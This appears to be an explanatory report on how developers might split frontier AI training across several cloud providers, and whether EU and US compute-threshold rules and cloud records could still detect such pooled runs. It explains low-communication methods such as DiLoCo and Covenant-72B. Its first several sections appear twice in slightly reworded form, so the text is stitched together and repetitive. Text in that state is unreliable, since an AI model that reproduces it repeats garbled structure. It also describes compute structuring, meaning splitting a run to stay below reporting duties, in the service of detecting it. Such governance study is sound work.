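# Detecting Frontier-Scale AI Training on Pooled, Short-Lived Cloud Capacity

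## What is a frontier-scale training run, and why has it been easy to see?

A frontier-scale training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models of its day. It uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developers have carried out nearly all of these runs in very large data centres. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have imposed duties, such as notifying a regulator or reporting safety incidents, on developers that use more than a set amount of computation on a model (a training threshold).

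The main legal thresholds are based on the amount of computation, wherever it happens. To check compliance, regulators have been able to rely on the fact that a very large training run needs a large and conspicuous installation. They could rely on this less if a developer used a pooled run, which is a single training run that uses capacity from several leases, accounts or cloud providers, perhaps with a broker assembling short rentals for the customer. Engineering constraints determine whether such a run could reach the sizes at which the laws apply, while the chance of anybody noticing it depends mostly on who keeps which records.

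### Counting the computation

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers are called parameters. A language model takes in a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In training, the developer's software runs a batch of text through the model (the forward pass) and measures the error in the predictions. It then works back through the model to find how much each parameter contributed to that error (the backward pass), and adjusts every parameter slightly. It repeats these steps many thousands of times, each time with the next batch of text.

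The unit of account is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A forward pass takes roughly two of these per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition, and a backward pass takes about twice as many. That makes six, and Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, accordingly put the two passes together at 6N operations, where N is the number of parameters. Multiplying by the number of training tokens, D, gives the total:

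$$C = 6ND$$

Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters, and Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, lists its training compute as 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Dividing that compute by six times the number of parameters gives about 15.6 trillion tokens of text. The formula is approximate, partly because it omits work repeated after a crash, but it is accurate enough to place a model above or below a threshold unless the model is close to it.

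The laws use both FLOP and FLOP per second, which are easy to confuse. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares FLOP to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP per second the car's speed. Thresholds for models are set in FLOP and thresholds for clusters in FLOP per second, so a slow cluster can still cross the model threshold if it runs long enough.

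### From FLOP to rented hours

Firms that rent out computing hardware over the internet, a business known as infrastructure as a service (IaaS), bill for AI chips by the GPU-hour (one chip for one hour), not by FLOP. Converting a legal threshold from FLOP into GPU-hours requires assumptions about the chip and how well the software uses it.

Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of about 0.99 × 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. No training run sustains that peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. At an assumed 40% of peak, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour.

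| Training compute | H100 GPU-hours | H100s needed for 90 days | Use in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 70,000 | about 32 | EU indicator for a general-purpose model |
| 10^25 FLOP | 7 million | about 3,250 | EU presumption of systemic risk |
| 10^26 FLOP | 70 million | about 32,500 | California's SB 53; the revoked US Executive Order 14110 |

These figures are approximate. A 10^25 FLOP run needs 9.4 million H100 GPU-hours at 30% of peak throughput and 5.6 million at 50%. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which the H100 handles at twice the speed of 16-bit, might take about half as many. Newer chips do more per hour, so analysts often state capacity in H100-equivalents.

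The figures in the chip column are even less fixed, because they depend on how long a developer is willing to wait. Seferis and Fist put a typical frontier run at about 100 days and assume that a developer would accept at most 18 months, after which the state of the art would have moved on. Over 18 months, 10^25 FLOP needs only about 530 H100s, and 10^26 FLOP about 5,300. The number of GPU-hours stays the same however long the run lasts, so a regulator can measure the size of a run more reliably by counting GPU-hours than by counting the chips in use at any given moment.

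Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic estimates that a 10^25 run costs $7–10 million and a 10^26 run $70–100 million. Using the table's figures, those costs work out to between $1 and $1.40 per GPU-hour. The lawyer Zach Harned cites Clark's estimate in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, written for the firm Fenwick before the American order was revoked.

### Why the chips sat together

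A frontier model is too big to fit on one chip, and one chip would take centuries to train it anyway, so developers divide the work in several ways at once. In data parallelism, as Seferis and Fist describe it, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different batches of text. After every forward and backward pass, the groups add up the corrections they have calculated, called gradients, so that all copies stay identical. In tensor parallelism, chips split a single layer of the model between them, so they must also exchange partial results during each pass.

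For a model with 405 billion parameters, each training step produces 810 gigabytes of gradients at two bytes per gradient. A single 400 Gbit/s link, the kind of speed Rahman calls standard in modern data centres, would carry that in about 16 seconds, and a cluster has many such links working in parallel. A consumer connection of 100 Mbit/s would need 18 hours, and the next step would require another 810 gigabytes. At that rate, training the model in the ordinary way over the internet would take too long to be practical.

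So the chips went into one place. Rahman adds some less fundamental reasons: maintenance staff can reach all the hardware, and chips that share memory recover more easily when one fails. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), an early and influential proposal for regulating AI through cloud companies, assumed that large training runs need clusters of thousands to tens of thousands of chips in the same physical location.

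An installation like that is hard to hide. Rahman argues that frontier-scale data centres draw too much power and cover too much ground to escape grid monitoring and satellite imagery, but whether this holds depends on the size of the run. An H100 draws about 700 watts on its own, so 32,500 of them draw about 23 megawatts, a substantial industrial load even without the surrounding servers and cooling. The 3,250 chips of a 90-day run at the EU threshold draw a tenth of that, which is one tenant's share of a big cloud site. An analyst could see the site in satellite images without learning anything about that tenant.

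Tenancy is also the normal arrangement at the top of the market. Cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so a photograph of a data centre does not show whose model is inside. Frontier training has been easy to see because the buildings are conspicuous, few firms can run them, and few customers can pay to use them. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud providers have the capability. When one provider supplies all the chips for a run, its records already cover the whole run.

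Low-communication training makes a run less dependent on a single site, because separate groups of chips train for many steps between exchanges of updates. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of technical enforcement options, finds that monitoring proposals generally assume centralised, identifiable data centres. It describes the strongest sceptical position in the field as the view that training may become physically undetectable within a decade. That prediction depends on distributed training continuing to scale, which the survey regards as unsettled.

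### What the laws count

The EU's AI Act sets the lower of the two main thresholds. Article 51, in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can amend this figure. Under Article 52, in the European Commission's edition, the developer (which the Act calls the "provider", not to be confused with the cloud provider) must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or of its becoming known that the model will meet it. A developer that has planned and funded a run of this size must therefore give notice before the run ends. The developer may argue in the notification that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission may also designate a model that nobody reported, if it becomes aware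 of one.

A model's cumulative training compute depends on what is counted. Estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes, and no agreed standard exists. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a broader count. As a general rule, they include all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 synthetic training samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, unless the data are publicly accessible. The guidelines exclude evaluations and other purely diagnostic work, as well as compute that helped only through what the staff learned from it.

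In its annex, the European Commission (2025) says that when a developer makes a model by merging or averaging sets of weights (the trained parameter values), the compute used to train those weights counts toward the model's total. Low-communication methods combine the work of separate groups of chips in much the same way, so a developer could hardly argue that each group had trained its own small model and that nobody had to count the total.

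The European Commission's guidelines let developers estimate training compute from hardware use or from the model's architecture, and require them to document the method, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The guidelines also use 10^23 FLOP as an indicator that a model is general-purpose. *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, from the trade outlet PPC Land, gives the permitted error as 30%. At the 10^25 FLOP line, 30% is about 2.1 million GPU-hours, so an auditor should not expect a developer's estimate to match its cloud invoices closely. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information and run its own evaluations.

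California's SB 53 has a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. According to Rahman, the law requires transparency and incident reporting from developers above that threshold, forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and imposes penalties of up to $1 million for violations. New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI.

An earlier federal rule, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, applied from October 2023 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. It still matters here because it tried to cover hardware as well as models. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) required reports from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It separately required reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster. Until the Commerce Department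 chose other conditions, a reportable cluster was a set of machines in a single data centre, with links of over 100 Gbit/s and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

The cluster rule's threshold equals about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, or about half as many in 8-bit. The order did not specify which applied, as Data Center Dynamics noted in *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute*. Both counts are well above the 32,500 chips that complete a 10^26 run in 90 days, so the rule could have missed a run of that size in one building, with no pooling involved. Rahman discusses a much stricter 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues for an international agreement that would require registration of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents.

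Commerce's later draft rule in the Federal Register (2024) kept the 10^20 figure, raised the networking condition to over 300 Gbit/s and dropped the requirement of a single data centre, so several sites joined by very fast links would have counted as one cluster. Pools of chips that communicate over ordinary internet connections would have met neither the earlier conditions nor the draft ones. The draft would also have required developers to report each quarter any training run above 10^26 operations, including runs planned up to six months ahead, however the chips were networked.

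### The duty and the evidence for it

Suppose a developer spreads a 10^25 FLOP training run evenly over ten cloud providers. Each provider bills about 700,000 GPU-hours, enough for 10^24 FLOP, and sees a customer well below any frontier threshold. The developer's total is still 10^25 FLOP, and once that total exceeds the threshold, the developer has the same duty to notify the Commission as if it had used a single cluster. But splitting the run may have removed the evidence that the duty applies, because the total is now recorded only in the developer's own books.

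This changes little for an honest developer, which can easily add up ten sets of invoices. The problem is a developer that stays silent. The Commission can demand documents, but it needs a reason to ask, and the phrase "becomes aware" in Article 52 assumes that it has some source of information. If the developer releases the model, its benchmark performance is one such source, and Article 51 lets regulators classify a model by capability as well as by compute. If the developer keeps the model to itself, regulators have much less evidence. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* says that one advantage of training compute is that regulators can verify it after training. I don't think a pooled run makes that false, but it does make verification depend on records that no single outsider holds.

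## What is a frontier-scale training run, and why has it been easy to see?

A frontier-scale training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models of its day. It uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developers have done nearly all of these runs inside very large data centres. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have based legal duties on the size of the run. A developer that uses more than a set amount of computation on a model (a training threshold) takes on duties such as notifying a regulator or reporting safety incidents.

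The main thresholds count computation wherever it happens, but regulators checking compliance have been able to rely on the fact that a very large run needs a large, conspicuous installation. They could rely on this less if a developer used a pooled run. A pooled run is one training run that uses capacity from several leases, accounts or cloud providers, perhaps with a broker assembling short rentals for the customer. It is an engineering question whether such a run could reach the sizes at which the laws apply, but the chance of anybody noticing it depends mostly on who keeps which records.

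### Counting the computation

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A language model takes in text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In training, the developer's software runs a batch of text through the model (the forward pass) and measures the error in the predictions. It then works back through the model to find how much each parameter contributed to that error (the backward pass) and adjusts every parameter slightly. The software repeats these steps on further batches many thousands of times.

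The unit of account is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A forward pass takes roughly two of these per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition, and a backward pass takes about twice as many. That makes six, and Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, accordingly put the two passes together at 6N operations, where N is the number of parameters. Multiplying by the number of training tokens, D, gives the total:

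$$C = 6ND$$

Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists its training compute as 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Dividing that compute by six times the parameter count implies about 15.6 trillion tokens of text. The formula is an approximation that leaves out, for example, work the developer repeats after a crash, but it is good enough to place a model above or below a threshold unless the model is close to it.

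The laws use both FLOP and FLOP per second, which are easy to confuse. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares FLOP to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP per second the car's speed. The laws set thresholds for models in FLOP and thresholds for clusters in FLOP per second, so a slow cluster can still train a model that crosses the model threshold if it runs long enough.

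### From FLOP to rented hours

Firms that rent out computing hardware over the internet, a business known as infrastructure as a service (IaaS), bill for AI chips by the GPU-hour (one chip for one hour), not by FLOP. Converting a legal threshold from FLOP into GPU-hours requires assumptions about the chip and how well the software uses it.

Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of about 0.99 × 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. No training run sustains that peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. At an assumed 40% of peak, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour.

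| Training compute | H100 GPU-hours | H100s needed for 90 days | Use in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 70,000 | about 32 | EU indicator for a general-purpose model |
| 10^25 FLOP | 7 million | about 3,250 | EU presumption of systemic risk |
| 10^26 FLOP | 70 million | about 32,500 | California's SB 53; the revoked US Executive Order 14110 |

These figures are approximate. A 10^25 FLOP run needs 9.4 million GPU-hours at 30% of peak throughput and 5.6 million at 50%. A developer that trains in 8-bit arithmetic, which the H100 handles at twice the speed, might need about half as many. Newer chips do more per hour, so analysts often state capacity in H100-equivalents.

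The figures in the chip column are even less firm, because they depend on how long a developer is willing to wait. Seferis and Fist put a typical frontier run at about 100 days and assume that a developer would accept 18 months at most, since the state of the art keeps advancing. Over 18 months, 10^25 FLOP needs only about 530 H100s and 10^26 about 5,300. The number of GPU-hours stays the same, so a regulator can judge the size of a run more reliably by counting GPU-hours than by counting the chips in use at any given moment.

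Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic estimated that a 10^25 run costs $7–10 million and a 10^26 run costs $70–100 million, according to Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law-firm note written before the American order was revoked. Based on the table's figures, that is between $1 and about $1.40 per GPU-hour.

### Why the chips sat together

A frontier model is too big to fit on one chip, and training it on one would take centuries. Developers therefore divide the work in several ways at once. In data parallelism, as Seferis and Fist describe it, many chips or groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different batches of text. After every forward and backward pass, they add up their proposed corrections, called gradients, so that all copies stay identical. In tensor parallelism, several chips split a single layer, so they must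 also exchange partial results during each pass.

For a model with 405 billion parameters, one set of gradients at two bytes per parameter comes to 810 gigabytes. A single 400 Gbit/s link, which Rahman calls standard in modern data centres, would carry that in about 16 seconds, and a cluster uses many such links in parallel. A consumer connection of 100 Mbit/s would need 18 hours, and the next training step would require another 810 gigabytes, so training such a model in the ordinary way over home internet would be impractical.

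So the chips went into one place. Rahman adds some less fundamental reasons: maintenance staff can reach all the hardware, and chips that share memory are less disrupted when one of them fails. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes regulating AI through cloud companies, and a lot of later work builds on it. It assumes that large training runs need clusters of thousands to tens of thousands of chips in one physical location.

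An installation like that is hard to hide. Rahman argues that frontier-scale data centres draw too much power and cover too much ground to escape grid monitoring and satellite imagery. But this depends on their size. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 32,500 of them draw some 23 megawatts, a substantial industrial load, even without the rest of the servers and the cooling. The 3,250 chips of a 90-day run at the EU threshold draw a tenth of that, which is one tenant's share of a big cloud site. An analyst could not learn anything about that tenant from satellite images of the site.

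The largest AI developers also typically rent their computing capacity. Cloud partners own virtually all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Frontier training has been easy to see because the buildings are conspicuous, few firms can run them, and few customers can pay for them. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud providers have the capability. When one provider hosts all the chips for a run, its records already cover the whole run.

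Low-communication training, in which separate groups of chips work independently for many steps and exchange updates only occasionally, makes a training run less dependent on a single site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of technical enforcement options, finds that monitoring proposals generally assume centralised, identifiable data centres. It treats the prediction that training may stop being physically detectable within a decade as the strongest sceptical position in the field. That prediction depends on distributed training continuing to scale, which the survey regards as unsettled.

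### What the laws count

The EU's AI Act sets the lower of the two main thresholds. Article 51, in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can amend this figure. Under Article 52, in the Commission's edition, the developer (which the Act calls the "provider", a term that here does not mean the cloud company) must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of it becoming known that the model will. A developer that knows a planned run will exceed the threshold must therefore give notice before the run ends. The developer may argue in the notification that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission may also designate a model that no one has reported, if it becomes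 aware of it.

There is no agreed standard for what counts as "cumulative" training compute. Estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out a broader count. As a general rule, they include all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 synthetic training samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, unless the data are publicly accessible. The guidelines exclude evaluations and other purely diagnostic work, as well as compute that helped only through what the staff learned from it.

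When a developer makes a model by merging or averaging sets of weights (the trained parameter values), the annex counts the compute used to train those weights toward the model's total (European Commission, 2025). Low-communication methods combine the work of separate groups of chips in much the same way, so the developer of a pooled run could hardly argue that each group had trained its own small model and that nobody was responsible for the total.

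Developers may estimate training compute from hardware use or from the model's architecture, and must document the method, according to the law firm WilmerHale in *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Commission's guidelines also use 10^23 FLOP as an indicator that a model is general-purpose. The permitted error is 30%, according to the trade outlet PPC Land in *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. At the 10^25 FLOP line, that is about 2.1 million GPU-hours, so an auditor who compares a developer's estimate with its cloud invoices should not expect a close match. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information and run its own evaluations.

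California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. According to Rahman, the law requires transparency and incident reporting from developers above that threshold, forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for violations. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI, New York's being the RAISE Act.

An earlier federal rule, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, applied from October 2023 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. It still matters here because it was meant to cover hardware as well as models. Section 4.2, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), required reports from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data) and, separately, from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster. Until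 the Commerce Department chose other conditions, a reportable cluster was a set of machines in a single data centre, with links of over 100 Gbit/s and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

The cluster rule's cutoff equals about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, or about half as many in 8-bit. Data Center Dynamics noted in *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* that the order did not specify which applied. The 32,500 chips that complete a 10^26 run in 90 days fall well below both figures, so the rule could have missed a threshold-sized run in one building, even without pooling. By contrast, a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues, which Rahman discusses, calls for an international agreement requiring registration of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents.

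Commerce's later draft rule (Federal Register, 2024) kept the 10^20 figure, raised the networking condition to over 300 Gbit/s and dropped the requirement of a single data centre. Several sites joined by very fast links would therefore have counted as one cluster. Pools of chips that communicate over ordinary internet connections would have met neither the original conditions nor the proposed ones. The draft would also have required developers to report each quarter any training run above 10^26 operations, including runs planned for the next six months, regardless of networking speed.

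### The duty and the evidence for it

Suppose a developer splits a training run of just over 10^25 FLOP evenly across ten cloud providers. Each provider bills about 700,000 GPU-hours, enough for 10^24 FLOP, and sees a customer well below the frontier thresholds. The developer must still notify the Commission, because its total compute is unchanged. But splitting the run may have removed the evidence that this duty applies, because only the developer's own records now show the total.

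This changes little for an honest developer, who can easily add up ten sets of invoices. If a developer stays silent, the Commission can demand documents, but it needs some reason to ask, and the phrase "becomes aware" in Article 52 assumes that it has a source of information. If the developer releases the model, its benchmark performance is one such source, and Article 51 allows classification by capability as well as by compute. If the developer keeps the model to itself, the Commission has much less evidence. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* says that one attraction of training compute is that regulators can verify it after training. That may still be possible for a pooled run, but only with records that no single outsider holds in full.

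When a reporting rule depends on hardware, splitting a run across smaller clusters can remove the duty to report. Executive Order 14110 also told Commerce to make American cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large models. The interim definition covered only models that used more than 10^26 operations and were trained on a cluster meeting the single-site, 100 Gbit/s and 10^20 conditions. A cloud provider would therefore not have had to report a foreign customer's run across smaller clusters. The cluster condition applied only to this foreign-customer report and not to the developer's own duty to report, although Harned reads it as applying to the 10^26 threshold generally.

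Compute structuring means splitting or altering a workload so that no part triggers a rule that the whole would trigger. The term comes from finance, where people break up large deposits to stay under a bank's reporting limit, and the parallel is closest where the cloud provider has its own reporting duty. Seferis and Fist include purpose in their definition, so a developer who rents from three providers only because none of them has enough free chips is pooling compute but not structuring it.

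Brokers and spot instances make pooling conceivable in the rental market. A broker resells, matches or combines capacity from several providers. It may stand between provider and user, in which case the provider may know only the broker's name. A spot instance is a cheap rented machine that the provider may take back at short notice, so a run that relied on spot instances would leave behind many short leases instead of one long contract.

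*Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that cloud providers keep records and verify what their largest customers do, much as banks must. Compute accounting means recording who used which chips for how long, so that someone can check the totals against declared uses. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a provider to identify its customers and, in stricter forms, their owners and the end users. Workload classification means inferring from metadata or measurements whether a rented machine is training a model, serving one to users or doing something else.

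A provider can do all of this for its own machines and still see only a tenth of the run. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a study of the governance problems these methods raise, suggests that monitoring data volumes and internet addresses might expose a run split across providers, though this would probably be difficult unless the providers share information. Seferis and Fist think detection is probably feasible and practical, but their method depends on providers reporting large workloads to each other or to a central body, which they say happens only in part today.

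## Can separate pools of chips train one model?

Developers have already trained single models on groups of chips scattered around the world and connected only by the internet. One of the largest of these runs, Covenant-72B, used about a twentieth of the compute that triggers EU duties.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* distinguishes between runs that a very large cloud company spreads over several of its own distant clusters and runs for which a community of participants pools its chips over the internet. A pooled run on rented cloud capacity would fall somewhere in between. Its blocks of chips would be larger and better connected than a volunteer's, but no single company would operate them all. Most of the published evidence covers one of the two settings in the paper, so some of what follows is interpolation.

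### From local SGD to DiLoCo

In low-communication training, a replica is a group of chips that holds a full copy of the model. H usually denotes the number of steps each replica takes alone between exchanges.

The simplest version is local SGD (stochastic gradient descent, the basic form of the training procedure). Each replica takes H steps on its own data, then the replicas average their parameters and continue from the average. This cuts communication by a factor of H. Rahman credits the method to a 2019 paper by Stich, although researchers had used forms of periodic synchronisation since the 1990s.

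Researchers at Google DeepMind adapted the idea to language models in 2023 and called the result DiLoCo, for "distributed low-communication". One round goes as follows:

1. Every replica loads the same shared weights and trains on its own share of the data for H steps, using a standard optimiser called AdamW (the inner optimiser).
2. Each replica subtracts its new weights from the shared weights it started with, which gives the change it has made.
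3. The system averages these changes over all replicas.
4. A second optimiser (the outer optimiser) treats the average change as if it were a gradient and uses it to update the shared weights.
5. Every replica loads the updated weights and begins the next round.

With M replicas, shared weights θ and replica m's own weights θ_m, steps 2 to 4 are:

$$\Delta_m = \theta^{(t-H)} - \theta_m^{(t)}, \qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Delta_m, \qquad \theta^{(t)} = \text{OuterOpt}\left(\theta^{(t-H)}, \Delta\right)$$

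For example, two replicas might start with the same parameter at 1.00. After H steps, one has moved it to 0.90 and the other to 0.94, an average decrease of 0.08. Local SGD would set the shared parameter to 0.92. DiLoCo's outer optimiser uses Nesterov momentum, which adds some of the movement from earlier rounds, so a parameter that has been falling for several rounds will typically end up below 0.92. This momentum greatly improves the model compared with plain averaging.

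*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), a study of DiLoCo by Charles and colleagues, notes another difference from earlier methods. The replicas keep the internal state of their inner optimisers between rounds, so they do not have to relearn suitable step sizes each time.

*DiLoCo* (Douillard and Feng, 2023) reported that eight replicas trained this way on a standard collection of web text performed as well as fully synchronised training while communicating 500 times less.

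### Streaming and Decoupled DiLoCo

DiLoCo reduces the total amount of data but not the peak. The links between replicas carry nothing for H steps, and then every replica has to send all its changes at once while its chips wait. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) spreads out the traffic by dividing the model into fragments and sending each one every H steps, at staggered times. With 24 fragments and H set to 24, a replica sends one fragment after every step. The replica continues training while a fragment is in transit and loads the merged version a few steps later. These short delays made little difference to model quality. Streaming DiLoCo also shrinks each transmitted number to 4 bits. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the combined saving at about 100-fold compared with ordinary data parallelism.

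The replicas still had to stay in step, so one slow or broken replica could hold up all the others. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, removed that requirement. In their version, each replica trains at its own pace, and the others continue if one drops out. The replicas send fragments to a central synchroniser, a program that runs on ordinary processors rather than AI chips. For each fragment, the synchroniser waits for updates from a minimum number of replicas (one in most of the tests), allows a short grace period for others to arrive, and then merges them. It gives more weight to replicas that have processed more text.

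In one test of the grace period, the team trained a model with 2 billion parameters on two generations of Google's TPU chips, the slower of which ran 18% behind the faster. When the synchroniser merged whatever arrived first, the average score on image tasks fell to 25.7, compared with 37.6 when it waited for every replica. Adding the grace period brought the score back to 37.0 without leaving any chips idle. This matters for a pooled run because a customer who rents from several providers would probably end up with a mixture of chips.

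Douillard, Rush and colleagues also compared training on eight decoupled replicas with ordinary training, using a model with 5 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. The decoupled replicas averaged 69.8 on text tasks and 58.8 on image tasks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training. Results were also close at up to 9 billion parameters, and in two small mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. But these experiments were small. Under the 6ND formula, the run with 5 billion parameters took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1/300 of the EU threshold.

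A larger test from the same project comes closer to the situation of a cloud customer. The blog post *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions, using links of 2–5 Gbit/s, which it describes as fairly easy to achieve with existing connections between data centres. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. In the post's simulation of eight data centres, the required bandwidth fell from 198 Gbit/s to 0.84 Gbit/s. Google owned all the sites and coordinated them with its own software. A customer with accounts at four different companies would have to build that software separately.

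### How long an exchange takes

For a model with 100 billion parameters, one full set of changes at 16 bits per parameter is 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits. Over a 1 Gbit/s link, each replica needs 1,600 seconds, about 27 minutes, to send its changes and another 27 minutes to receive the merged result. If the software compresses the data 100-fold, each direction takes 16 seconds and the whole exchange takes about half a minute.

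What this means for a run depends on the number of exchanges. Epoch AI works out that DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, needed about 235,000 training steps for its 14.8 trillion tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on the same amount of text would use about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold. If it also took 235,000 steps, the replicas would spend the following time on exchanges:

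| Exchange pattern | No compression | 100-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 24 years | 87 days |
| After every 30 steps | 290 days | 3 days |

Neither technique is enough alone. A 90-day run would take roughly twice as long with only compression, and more than nine months longer with only local steps. With both, the exchanges take up about 3% of the time, and Streaming DiLoCo could overlap most of that with computation. The calculation assumes that a central program merges the updates and returns a single result. If replicas download each other's updates directly, each replica's incoming data grows with the number of replicas.

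### What developers have trained

INTELLECT-1, from the company Prime Intellect, was an early demonstration at a meaningful size. Prime Intellect trained the 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, using 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Approved participants contributed up to 14 machines with eight H100s each. The company used DiLoCo with 100 local steps and sent updates as 8-bit numbers. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the machines computed for about 38 minutes and then synchronised for 8.3 minutes, spending roughly 82% of the time on training. Epoch AI gives the synchronisation time as 7 minutes.

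Lidin and colleagues trained a much bigger model of their own, Covenant-72B. Rahman calls its training the largest published run based on DiLoCo, with 72.7 billion parameters and 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP of compute. That compute is about 20 times less than 10^25 FLOP and about 200 times less than 10^26.

The Covenant team used a variant called SparseLoCo, which compresses updates much more. The software divides the model's weights into chunks of 4,096 values and sends only the 64 largest changes in each chunk, rounded to 2 bits each. Including the labels that identify those 64 values, an update is 146 times smaller than one that sends every value at 32 bits. Each replica stores what it left out and adds it, slightly reduced, to its next update. This technique, called error feedback, may be why such coarse rounding worked. When Douillard, Rush and colleagues rounded their updates to 2 bits without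 it, the model's error rose by 32%, whereas rounding to 4 bits barely raised it.

Each participant in Covenant supplied at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Participants trained alone for 20 minutes at a time (30 local steps) and then exchanged updates in about 70 seconds, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. Anyone could join, and at least 70 participants contributed during the run, about 17 of them in a typical round. A program scored each update by checking whether it improved the model. The published batch sizes and round times imply that the run took around 80 days.

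Lidin and colleagues give link speeds of up to 110 Mbit/s for sending and 500 Mbit/s for receiving, which are hard to reconcile with their other figures. Even after 146-fold compression, an update for this model is about 2 gigabytes, and sending that at 110 Mbit/s takes nearly two and a half minutes, twice as long as the entire reported exchange. The figures would roughly fit if the speeds were in megabytes per second, or about 0.9 and 4 Gbit/s. Covenant would then be better evidence about links between data centres than about home broadband.

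The table compares the two runs with two models trained in conventional clusters. Lidin and colleagues tested all four themselves in the same way. The scores are percentages of correct answers. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, HellaSwag involves choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, and MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects. Each MMLU question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

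| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training site | Internet | Internet | Cluster | Cluster |
| Parameters (billions) | 10 | 72.7 | 65 | 70 |
| Tokens (trillions) | 1 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Approximate FLOP | 6 × 10^22 | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.8 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| MMLU | 32.7 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

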